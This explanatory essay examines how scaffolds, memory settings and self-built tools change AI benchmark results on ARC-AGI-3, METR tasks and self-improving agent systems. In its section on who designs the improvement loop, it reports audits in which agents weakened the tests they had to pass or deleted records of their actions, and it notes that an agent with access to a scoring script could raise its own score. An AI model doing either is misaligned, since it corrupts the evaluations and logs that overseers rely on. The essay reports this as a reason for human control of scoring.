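### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. On each turn they press one of up to five keys, undo their last move or select a cell. Nothing changes until they act, so quick reflexes don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide. The first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what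 the player has learned.

The score depends on the number of moves. For each completed level, it is roughly:

> Level score = (human baseline moves / agent's moves)²

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slow levels but not for unfinished ones. Thinking between moves isn't counted, but restarting a level counts as a move, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes.

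Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that finishes all five but takes 1.6 times as many moves as the baseline scores 39%, so very different play can produce similar scores.

This way of scoring reflects ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires human-like efficiency. The paper acknowledges that efficiency could also refer to time, computing or data, but uses the number of moves as a proxy for all of them.

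### Why ARC Prize wanted a plain setup

For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. It told each model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. At launch, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

ARC Prize wanted to avoid crediting a model for the intelligence of its scaffold's designer. To show an extreme case, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves people had made. Less obviously, a designer who has studied the games can put useful strategies into the instructions or choose tools that suit the puzzles. ARC Prize wanted models to start as its human testers did, with no preparation for this kind of game.

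For the same reason, official scores come from 55 semi-private games that developers can't study in advance. Another 55 are for a competition, and the 25 public games are easier and serve only as a demonstration. ARC Prize suspects that developers had trained models on puzzles resembling its earlier benchmarks, whether or not they meant to. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colour for each number in a puzzle, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for.

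A specialised program can also do fairly well without general intelligence. The winner of a 2025 preview contest used a small neural network that learned which moves were likely to change the picture. It scored 12.58%, far more than any leading language model scored at launch, though the games were different.

ARC Prize also tested scaffolds by hiring researchers to build them around three public games, then running them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that engineered scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games. But the game with the large gain wasn't one of the three the researchers had worked on, so the scaffold seems to have carried over to some new games and not others.

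### What the standard setup threw away

ARC Prize at first attributed the low scores, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, to the models' reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff used coding agents to study 160 replays and reasoning records, then checked the findings by hand. In one game, Opus completed the first level in 37 moves despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake. GPT-5.5 more often produced the right idea but failed to turn it into a plan.

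In July 2026, OpenAI proposed a different explanation for its own models' low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard setup made GPT-5.6 Sol forget what it had learned:

1. Before each move, the model reasons privately about the game. It then replies with a move and perhaps a brief note.
2. The scaffold keeps the move and the note but discards the private reasoning.
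3. On the next turn, the model has to work out the game again without its earlier plans and insights.
4. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the scaffold also drops the oldest moves.

The fourth step can take effect early. A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 grids. One level of a public game takes people about 50 moves, so by the end a model could no longer access the first grids.

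OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past level one.

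A score of 38.3% is closer to ordinary human play than it looks, because ARC Prize's baseline leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester would score 48%.

The experiment shows that the setup caused much of Sol's trouble, but it doesn't refute ARC Prize's diagnosis. Sol still lost more than 60 points with its memory restored, and OpenAI didn't report new scores for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 made its mistake about teleporting within the first 37 moves, probably too early for missing history to be the cause. Losing its reasoning after each move may still have made the mistake harder to correct.

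### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran its own version of OpenAI's comparison on the semi-private games. Its *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The *Provider Adapter* also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. Each row below shows a different setting for how much the model reasons before it replies.

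| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

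The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter but affected it a lot with the Standard harness, presumably because the model had to work out so much again on every turn. Even so, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is hard to explain. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

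The runs at maximum effort were the cheapest in both setups, although more reasoning usually costs more. A model that understands a game needs fewer moves, and the tester pays for a new reply with every move. On the games that Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

Memory doesn't explain all of Astra's lead over earlier models. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra scored 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 98.6% on the harder ones.

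Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Measured by cost, however, Astra was less efficient than people. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while each human attempt cost ARC Prize about $13, plus $5 if the person succeeded.

OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure in its opening summary and said that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and labels the setup. In March it had planned to keep scaffolds off the official leaderboard, mainly because some were built specifically for its games. That objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because it uses features that OpenAI offers for any task.

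Later models have improved in the plain setup too. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) reports that the model used 64.1% fewer moves than the human baseline on the public games.

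*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness. Fable scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when both used the same setup, although comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 79% would suggest that Astra was better at the games. The best of these scores with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months, so models are becoming much better at managing without help.

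### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other teams have reported even larger gains from scaffolds. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 using Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source kit for building agents. The same model had scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Strands Agents report argues that the difference shows how much intelligence goes unused without a harness.

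The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private set of 55. With the standard setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the public games are easier. That might account for a moderate part of the increase from 30% to nearly 100%, but probably not for most of it. The makers also reported the 99.95% themselves, and ARC Prize doesn't verify scores on public games by default.

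Strands Agents added software for these games to its harness, which it describes as the same minimal one that developers use in their products. That may be true of its core. The added software turns each grid into text, logs every move and requires the model to write its next moves to a file in a set format. The model can also search the log and run its own programs. Some of this design came from PRO-LONG, an earlier research harness whose makers had tried it on the same benchmark. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

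Another harness, Schema, directs the model's play more closely. The model has to write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whenever a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat.

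*Schema* (2026) explains that its tests covered the 183 levels of the public games because ARC Prize doesn't release the other sets for general academic use. Using public games makes it difficult to tell how much of the score depends on the designers' knowledge of them.

### Elaborate scaffolds that made no difference

On software tasks, a more elaborate scaffold may add nothing. METR usually tests models with its own scaffolds, and critics have suggested that models would do better in commercial coding agents because the makers of those agents have put so much work into them. In February 2026, METR checked this by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with both kinds of scaffold.

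METR had already tested Opus with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It had tested GPT-5 with Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and more copies rate the proposals. It then ran Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, and Claude Code can also start helper agents.

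To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used a *bootstrap*, which draws many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR also considered whether the commercial agents had run out of tokens. Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus was still gaining from extra tokens in Claude Code when it reached the limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

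Claude Code and Codex have features that suit a programmer who checks in from time to time, but these features may be a disadvantage when an agent works alone. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus once completed a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

The result doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good, because estimates of time horizons are so uncertain that a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. METR also thinks that small changes to how it connected the products to its tests might have helped, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5. But earlier tests with three other models also found no major improvement, so a large hidden advantage seems unlikely.

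### One job in seven scaffolds

A scaffold can greatly affect cost even when it does little to improve success. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to agents built from seven scaffolds and five models, though not in every combination. The agent had to find a reported issue in an online software project, create a branch (a separate copy for changes), apply a supplied correction, save it, submit it for review and count the files in a folder. After each run, the researchers checked the project itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

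The two simplest scaffolds, pi and Tau, completed every run and cost between 1/28 and 1/5 as much as the other five, which included Claude Code and Codex. One small model completed the job in every scaffold the team tried, but its cost varied by a factor of 139. Larger scaffolds probably cost more because they send longer instructions and more tool descriptions with each request.

These costs are estimates from list prices and leave out the discounts that companies often give for repeated text, so the real differences could be smaller. The job was also short and clearly specified, so the study provides little evidence about work in which an agent might benefit from planning or helpers. The team ran most configurations only once, but ran those with local models three more times.

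The researchers set out to compare two ways of giving an agent access to tools, an ordinary command line and the Model Context Protocol (a standard format for describing tools to models), but found no stable difference. The cost ratio between the two ranged from 0.43 to 29 across matched pairs, partly because the choice of scaffold had so much influence. Agents also frequently ignored the kind of access they were supposed to use. Testers who list an agent's tools without checking which ones it called may therefore describe the wrong conditions.

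### When scaffolding matters

The results on puzzles and software are compatible because the setups left out different things. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives a model no tools and discards its reasoning. METR's simple scaffolds already let a model run commands and see the results, so replacing them with Claude Code or Codex adds only conveniences.

The kind of task probably matters too. A programming agent's progress is saved in its files, so if it forgets why it changed a line, it can read the code again and run the tests. A puzzle grid shows where everything is now but not what the model has learned about the rules. Without its earlier reasoning, the model has to infer those rules again from its record of moves, which may no longer include the earliest ones.

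Some failures have causes that a given scaffold doesn't address. The Duke scaffold didn't help Opus 4.6 on one of ARC Prize's games, perhaps because the model never worked out the central rule. A scaffold also can't improve results on tasks where the model already succeeds every time. We should expect the largest gains on long tasks where the model can handle the individual steps but lacks information or tools it needs in the plain setup.

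A model's training also affects which setup suits it. OpenAI trains its models to continue from their earlier reasoning, so a setup that removes this reasoning both restricts them and differs from what they were trained on. METR's preliminary tests suggest that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. Using the same scaffold for every model keeps the conditions equal, but may still favor one company's models.

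### Removing a handicap or supplying an ability

Scaffolding can raise a model's score by removing a handicap, like turning the lights back on for a student taking an exam in the dark, or by supplying the ability being tested, like giving the student the answers. The size of the increase doesn't show which happened. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games include examples close to each case.

| Setup | What it provides | Score on the public games |
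|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Recent history and the model's own notes | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | The model's earlier reasoning and a summary of older history | 38.3% |
| Schema | A method for turning the rules into a program, testing it and planning with it | 95.35% |
| ARC Prize's replay program | Moves that people had made | 100%, whatever the model |

One way to tell whether a score reflects the model's ability or the scaffold is to put different models into the same scaffold. The replay program gets a perfect score with any model, so its score is no evidence of the model's ability. With retained reasoning and compaction, Astra did far better than Sol, even on harder games, so those scores do depend on the model. The published scores for Schema are inconclusive because all the models that Zeng and colleagues used were strong and scored close together.

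Another check is to try the scaffold on new tasks. One that contains solutions to particular games won't help elsewhere, but one that only restores a model's memory should help with many kinds of long task. OpenAI uses its two settings for everything from conversation to programming, so they weren't designed around ARC Prize's puzzles. Schema's method of writing and testing rules could also work more widely, since scientists do something similar. Running Schema on the semi-private games would be a better test than getting another perfect score on the public ones.

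Giving a model its earlier reasoning makes the comparison with human players more equal, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A code interpreter gives the model an advantage over them. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra wrote programs to search for a solution, which the human players couldn't do.

The Standard harness is harder to classify than this suggests, because it lets the model keep notes. Astra's notes were compact and precise, which probably contributed to its 62.7% score. Doctors need the same skill when they leave notes for a colleague at the end of a shift, but no hospital would change doctors after every question to the patient. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Someone could reasonably agree and still accept that the higher score better represents what Astra can do in ordinary use.

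Handicaps can be hard to notice. In one setup that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, a mistake in a configuration file caused the online service to refuse every request. The agent did what it could and reported partial success, so the run looked like an ordinary failure. The agent mentioned the problem only in its closing message. Once the researchers corrected the file, the agent completed the job in all three attempts.

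Zhong and Zhu (2026) argue in *AI Harness Engineering* that people too readily credit or blame the model for what a whole system does. They would attribute a failure to the model only if the scaffold and surroundings were adequate. To separate the causes, they propose testing the same model at four levels of support. The first provides only the task and the project's files. The second adds a list of tools, the third adds written background and a record of progress, and the fourth adds procedures for reproducing faults and checking repairs.

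When Zhong and Zhu tried this on one programming task, the higher levels produced better evidence of what the agent had done and whether its repair worked. A single task can't show how much each level improves success in general. Their definition also requires someone to decide what counts as adequate, and OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about that.

### Whether the ability was already there

OpenAI concluded that much of Sol's confusion "was not inherent to the model itself". The settings gave Sol no hints about the games and no new tools, and they did not change the network. So the extra 25 points must have come from something Sol could already do when it had access to its own reasoning.

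This is a good argument for the 38.3%, but it doesn't apply to every improvement from a scaffold. Schema also leaves the network unchanged, but it supplies a way of working that people designed. A novice cook may make an excellent dinner from a good recipe, but that doesn't show that the cook could have invented the dish. Sol's 95.35% with Schema shows that it can follow the method well, which a weaker model might not manage.

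Before OpenAI's experiment, Todd held that AGI doesn't exist until somebody has built the scaffolding, however good the underlying model is. That view seems to conflict with the experiment's result.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Todd's objection doesn't apply to Sol's improvement, because OpenAI had already built retained reasoning and compaction and was using them in its products. It would apply to a claim that Sol could have scored 95% before anyone had built something like Schema. That claim might still be true of the network's potential, but nobody could have used or demonstrated that potential.

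As an example of what models still lacked, Todd mentioned that the leading ones couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By July, Sol had completed *Pokémon FireRed* with a harness that let it see only the screen. Such gaps can close quickly, but because Sol was a newer model, its success doesn't show whether the earlier ones had needed better scaffolding or more ability.

Which position is more useful depends on the decision. A company choosing an agent this month needs to know what the agent can do with existing software. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release has more reason to worry about hidden ability, because others may build a better scaffold later, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

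The line between model and scaffold also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a technique outside researchers applied to GPT-3. OpenAI later developed it internally and built it into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from today's harnesses will be absorbed in the same way. This has already partly happened with retained reasoning and compaction, which developers can turn on through OpenAI's own service.

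TNW objects that an assembled system achieved Astra's 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But OpenAI also sells access to the settings, so a customer can assemble much the same system. The problem is greater when someone else builds the scaffold. If the AGI threshold were 90% on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it at release and above it once Zeng and colleagues had built Schema, although the network had not changed.

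## Systems that build their own tools and scaffolding

People designed Schema, the harness that took GPT-5.6 Sol past 90% on the public games. An agent that can write and run programs could build some of that software itself. If it does so during a test, no outsider has supplied that part of the scaffold, so it is harder to say whether the score counts as out-of-the-box performance.

### Five degrees of self-building

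Systems differ in how much they build and how long they keep it.

1. *Notes and private notation.* The system writes down what it has learned, sometimes in a shorthand of its own. GPT-6 Astra did this in ARC Prize's puzzle games.
2. *Programs for one task.* The system writes software for the problem in front of it and then discards it. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, describe an agent that was repairing the code of a library catalogue and wrote a program to display the catalogue's specialised files.
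3. *Tools kept for later tasks.* Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses. One of them, Hermes, has a "self-improving skill loop", where a skill is a reusable file of instructions.
4. *Redesign of the system's own scaffold.* Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent rewrite the program that runs it, including its tools and its way of working.
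5. *Training of new models.* Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe SOAR, a system that retrains a language model on records of its own attempts to solve puzzles.

Only the fifth degree changes the model. A claim about the original model then no longer applies to the result, because S in the complete claim is now a different system.

Some of these changes also make later changes easier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts self-improvement as *recursive* if a change the system keeps affects how it makes the next one. For example, a better code editor helps an agent rewrite itself, while a better tool for reading library files doesn't.

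### What GPT-6 Astra built

In the Standard harness, Astra could build nothing except notes, which ARC Prize found it wrote in a compact code. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for three changes to moving parts, which Astra identified by colour number. In another, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the player's position, load and direction. Astra also listed each control's coordinates and effect. Other models have written similar but less precise notes.

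ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from Duke University that lets the model run its own code in a sealed-off space called a sandbox. Astra wrote a different set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote maze_solver.py to find routes. It then added combat_solver.py for the rules of fighting, patrol_solver.py for guards that move, and sync_state.py to compare its predictions with what happened. For more complicated games, it wrote small software libraries.

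*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness that adds every move and the resulting grid to a log, which the model can search with code. A log can exceed 320,000 lines, far more than fits in the context window. The instructions are only about 30 lines long and include no request for a simulation of the game, but models sometimes write one anyway. In a game about steering two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote the rules as a program, extended it as new levels added switches, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

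Fox and colleagues also measured which tools mattered, by giving GPT-5.5 the log and adding one kind of access at a time.

| What GPT-5.5 could do | Average score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Read the log | 23.1% |
| Also search it for text | 27.2% |
| Also run Python programs | 38.3% |
| Also write and edit files | 41.2% |

Running programs added 11 points, while writing and editing files added only 3. Deleting all the agent's files before each turn made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-5.5 could easily rewrite its programs when it needed them. Its notes helped little when it could search a complete record.

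### Asking an agent to build

Xia and colleagues tested an agent that can build its own tools while repairing software. It starts with only a command line and instructions that encourage it to write tools. After every step, it gets a prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. The table shows results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 problems.

| Instructions | Problems solved | Tools built per problem |
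|---|---|---|
| None about tools | 62% | 0 |
| Encouragement at the start | 64% | 2.9 |
| Encouragement and a reminder after every step | 76% | 3.3 |

Most of the improvement came with the reminder, although the agent built only slightly more tools. Xia and colleagues think the reminder led it to design tools for the particular problem. Each problem is worth two points, so the reminder's 12-point gain is only six problems. On a full set of 500 problems, the complete method raised the score from 70.6% to 75.4% and the average cost per problem from 56 to 68 cents.

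Weaker models can do worse when asked to build their own tools. The score of GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model in the study, fell from 44% to 14% because the model misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A test that encourages every model to build tools may therefore underestimate the weaker ones.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead:

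1. The process starts with one coding agent, which has a command line and a simple file editor.
2. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
4. The new version takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

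After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models stayed the same, but the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a process that kept only immediate improvements would have missed it.

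Zhang and colleagues also tried having the original agent make all the changes. Progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues made it easier to see which changes helped. They began with a command line and let GPT-5.4 edit seven kinds of component, each in its own files. For each edit, the model predicted which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. The next round checked the predictions and undid edits that hadn't worked. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The human-designed Codex scored 71.9%.

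The researchers then put one kind of component at a time into the original scaffold.

| Components added | Score | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | |
| Long-term memory (12 lessons about awkward cases) | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools (a command-line program that also shows hints from nearby files) | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware (software that forces a final check) | 71.9% | +2.2 |
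| System prompt (standing instructions) | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All of them | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues explain that several components made the agent recheck its work, which used up its time. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the memory alone and 53.3% with the complete scaffold. GPT-5.4 was also poor at predicting which tasks would get worse from one round to the next. It predicted only 11% of them, compared with about half of the tasks that improved.

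These scores may overstate how well the scaffold works, because Lin and colleagues developed it and chose the best version on the same 89 tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does AI research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues guarded against the same problem by choosing between versions on data the agent couldn't see. They also gave every version the same budget, so that none could win by using more resources. In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

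### Whether self-building removes the line

If agents can improve their own scaffolds, the distinction between out-of-the-box and scaffolded performance may not last. The argument goes like this:

1. Out-of-the-box performance is what a model achieves with a minimal, general-purpose scaffold.
2. A command line and somewhere to store files make up such a scaffold, and they are enough to write almost any program.
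3. A capable model could therefore start with them and build whatever better scaffold a person would have supplied.
4. Its score with the better scaffold would then be out-of-the-box performance too.

The puzzle games provide some of the best evidence for step 3. Schema requires models to write the rules of each game as a program, and WorldModeler, another harness, has about 600 lines of instructions for doing so. With PRO-LONG's short instructions, models wrote such programs unprompted and scored within four points of both harnesses when all had the same limit on moves. So strong models can work out for themselves part of the method that people built into Schema.

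But a model that could build a better scaffold may not do so. Without PRO-LONG's log, GPT-5.5 could still save every grid to a file and search the files with code. It wrote many notes but scored 24.0%, compared with 41.2% when the harness kept the log. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could have written tools from the command line, but did so only when its instructions suggested it. The distinction between the two kinds of performance still mattered for these models, but it should matter less as models get better at identifying missing tools and scaffolding.

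### Who designed the loop

One objection is that people still designed the improvement process. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it selects agents from the archive, and Lin and colleagues prevented their system from editing the scoring software or switching models. Some newer systems can change more of this process. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which an agent can also rewrite the instructions for proposing its successor.

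Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent could take over the improvement process from the human-built one. Each agent ran the process three times, for 50 rounds per run. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one, and the runs varied too much to show which was better. The experiment suggests that the improved agent could do the job without an obvious loss of quality, but not that self-improvement was speeding up.

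People have good reason to keep control of the scoring. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites audits in which agents weakened the tests they had to pass or deleted records of their actions. AIDE² once repaired a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed, but an agent with the same access could also have raised its own score.

Despite this objection, the agents can still count as builders, just as an engineer who designs a machine to a customer's specification has still designed it. But the human-made process in AIDE² set the goal and also tested 99 proposals, rejecting 92 of them. The agent and that process therefore produced the improved score together, and F in the complete claim should include both. A system would have a better claim to have built its own scaffold if it received only a task and a command line and decided for itself to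 test many designs.

### Where the feedback comes from

All these systems improved on tasks that a program could score. According to Chollet and colleagues, the AI of 2025 could reliably automate a task only if its training covered the subject and the result could be checked. They expected general-purpose methods of improving a harness to need checkable results too.

ARC Prize's games suit self-building because they give immediate feedback. After each move, Astra's sync_state.py could compare the predicted grid with the real one and reveal a mistaken rule. An agent that wrote a program to help it negotiate contracts might wait months to find out whether the program had helped, and even then might not know why a deal had failed. METR found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, which suggests that self-building will also progress more slowly on those tasks.

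Scores can be misleading even when they arrive quickly. Srikanth and colleagues point out that if a worse version gets a lucky score, it becomes the basis for every later rewrite. Notes and temporary programs carry less risk, because a mistake in one usually affects only the current task. This objection applies more to redesigned scaffolds than to the first two degrees of self-building. It is serious for AGI because a system that could improve itself only where a program marks the answers could not improve at much of the work people do.

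### Whether the tools carry over

A scaffold that a system built for one set of tasks may not help with others. *RRSI* (2026) warns that when a system practises on the same tasks repeatedly, an apparent improvement may come from chance or from quirks of those tasks. Shah and Kathrotia saw this when raising an agent's limit from 12 turns to 18 improved its results on the practice tasks but worsened them on a separate set, so their system rejected the change. The final scaffold solved 16 of 40 new software repair tasks, compared with two for the original.

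Gains on new kinds of task range from large to almost none. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. AIDE²'s improvements carried over to four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, unlike anything it had practised on. But the scaffold that Lin and colleagues developed on Terminal-Bench 2 solved two more of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified than the scaffold it started from (75.6% compared with 75.2%), although it also used 12% fewer tokens. With robots, *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) found that improved skills sometimes helped with tasks that had not prompted any of the changes, although the researchers used those tasks to check that new versions hadn't got worse.

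A scaffold may also suit only the model it was made for. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 with scaffolds that three automatic methods had made with Claude Opus 4.6. The scaffolds raised Haiku's score by 5.6, 1.4 and 0.2 percentage points. In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026), one automatically improved scaffold did worse than the original when the researchers switched to a more verbose model, which ran out of room in its context window and gave no answer on up to 99 of 372 tasks.

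For a claim of AGI, it matters more that a system can build a suitable tool for each new kind of work before time runs out than that its tools work everywhere. Tax software is useless for designing a bridge, but an engineer can learn or write other software.

### Six hours to build a tool

Suppose an agent takes two hours to complete a certain kind of task. It could first spend six hours building a tool that cuts the time to half an hour. The tool saves an hour and a half per task, so the agent recovers the time spent building it after 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 tasks. In t hours, the agent completes t/2 tasks without the tool, or 2(t − 6) if it builds the tool first. Suppose also that a human expert takes one hour per task and builds nothing.

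| Time available | Agent that builds the tool | Agent that doesn't | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 tasks | 3 tasks | 6 tasks |
| 8 hours | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 hours | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 hours | 68 | 20 | 40 |

If the AGI threshold were defined as matching the expert, the agent that builds tools would fail an eight-hour test and easily pass a 40-hour one. The agent that doesn't build tools would fail a test of any length. Being allowed to build tools doesn't increase the agent's output in a six-hour test, but more than triples it in a 40-hour one. A fair comparison would also let the expert build tools, which could change the result again.

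The advantage shrinks if the tool doesn't suit every task. If it worked on only one task in five, tasks would take 1.7 hours on average. The agent would then complete 20 tasks in the 34 hours left after building, the same number as without the tool.

Real systems differ widely in how much they must be used before they save more resources than their development took. Shah and Kathrotia ran 100 trials to develop their scaffold, which then needed about 47,000 tokens per task instead of 115,000. After fewer than 100 tasks, it had saved as many tokens as the trials used. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks and, according to Xia and colleagues, costs around $22,000. For the same money, their basic agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet could attempt about 39,000 software repairs.

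The result also depends on when the clock starts. If the agent in the example already had its tool from an earlier job, it would complete 80 tasks instead of 68 in 40 hours. An employer who plans to use the agent for years might reasonably ignore the six hours spent building the tool. Someone who wants to know how well the agent copes with unfamiliar work should count those hours, and should check that it starts without tools made for the same kind of task.

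## Uneven ability profiles and how to score them

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a test of research mathematics and 41.4% on a test of routine office work. A system has a *jagged profile* if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. People who agree on every score can still disagree about whether such a system is an AGI, because they may combine the scores differently.

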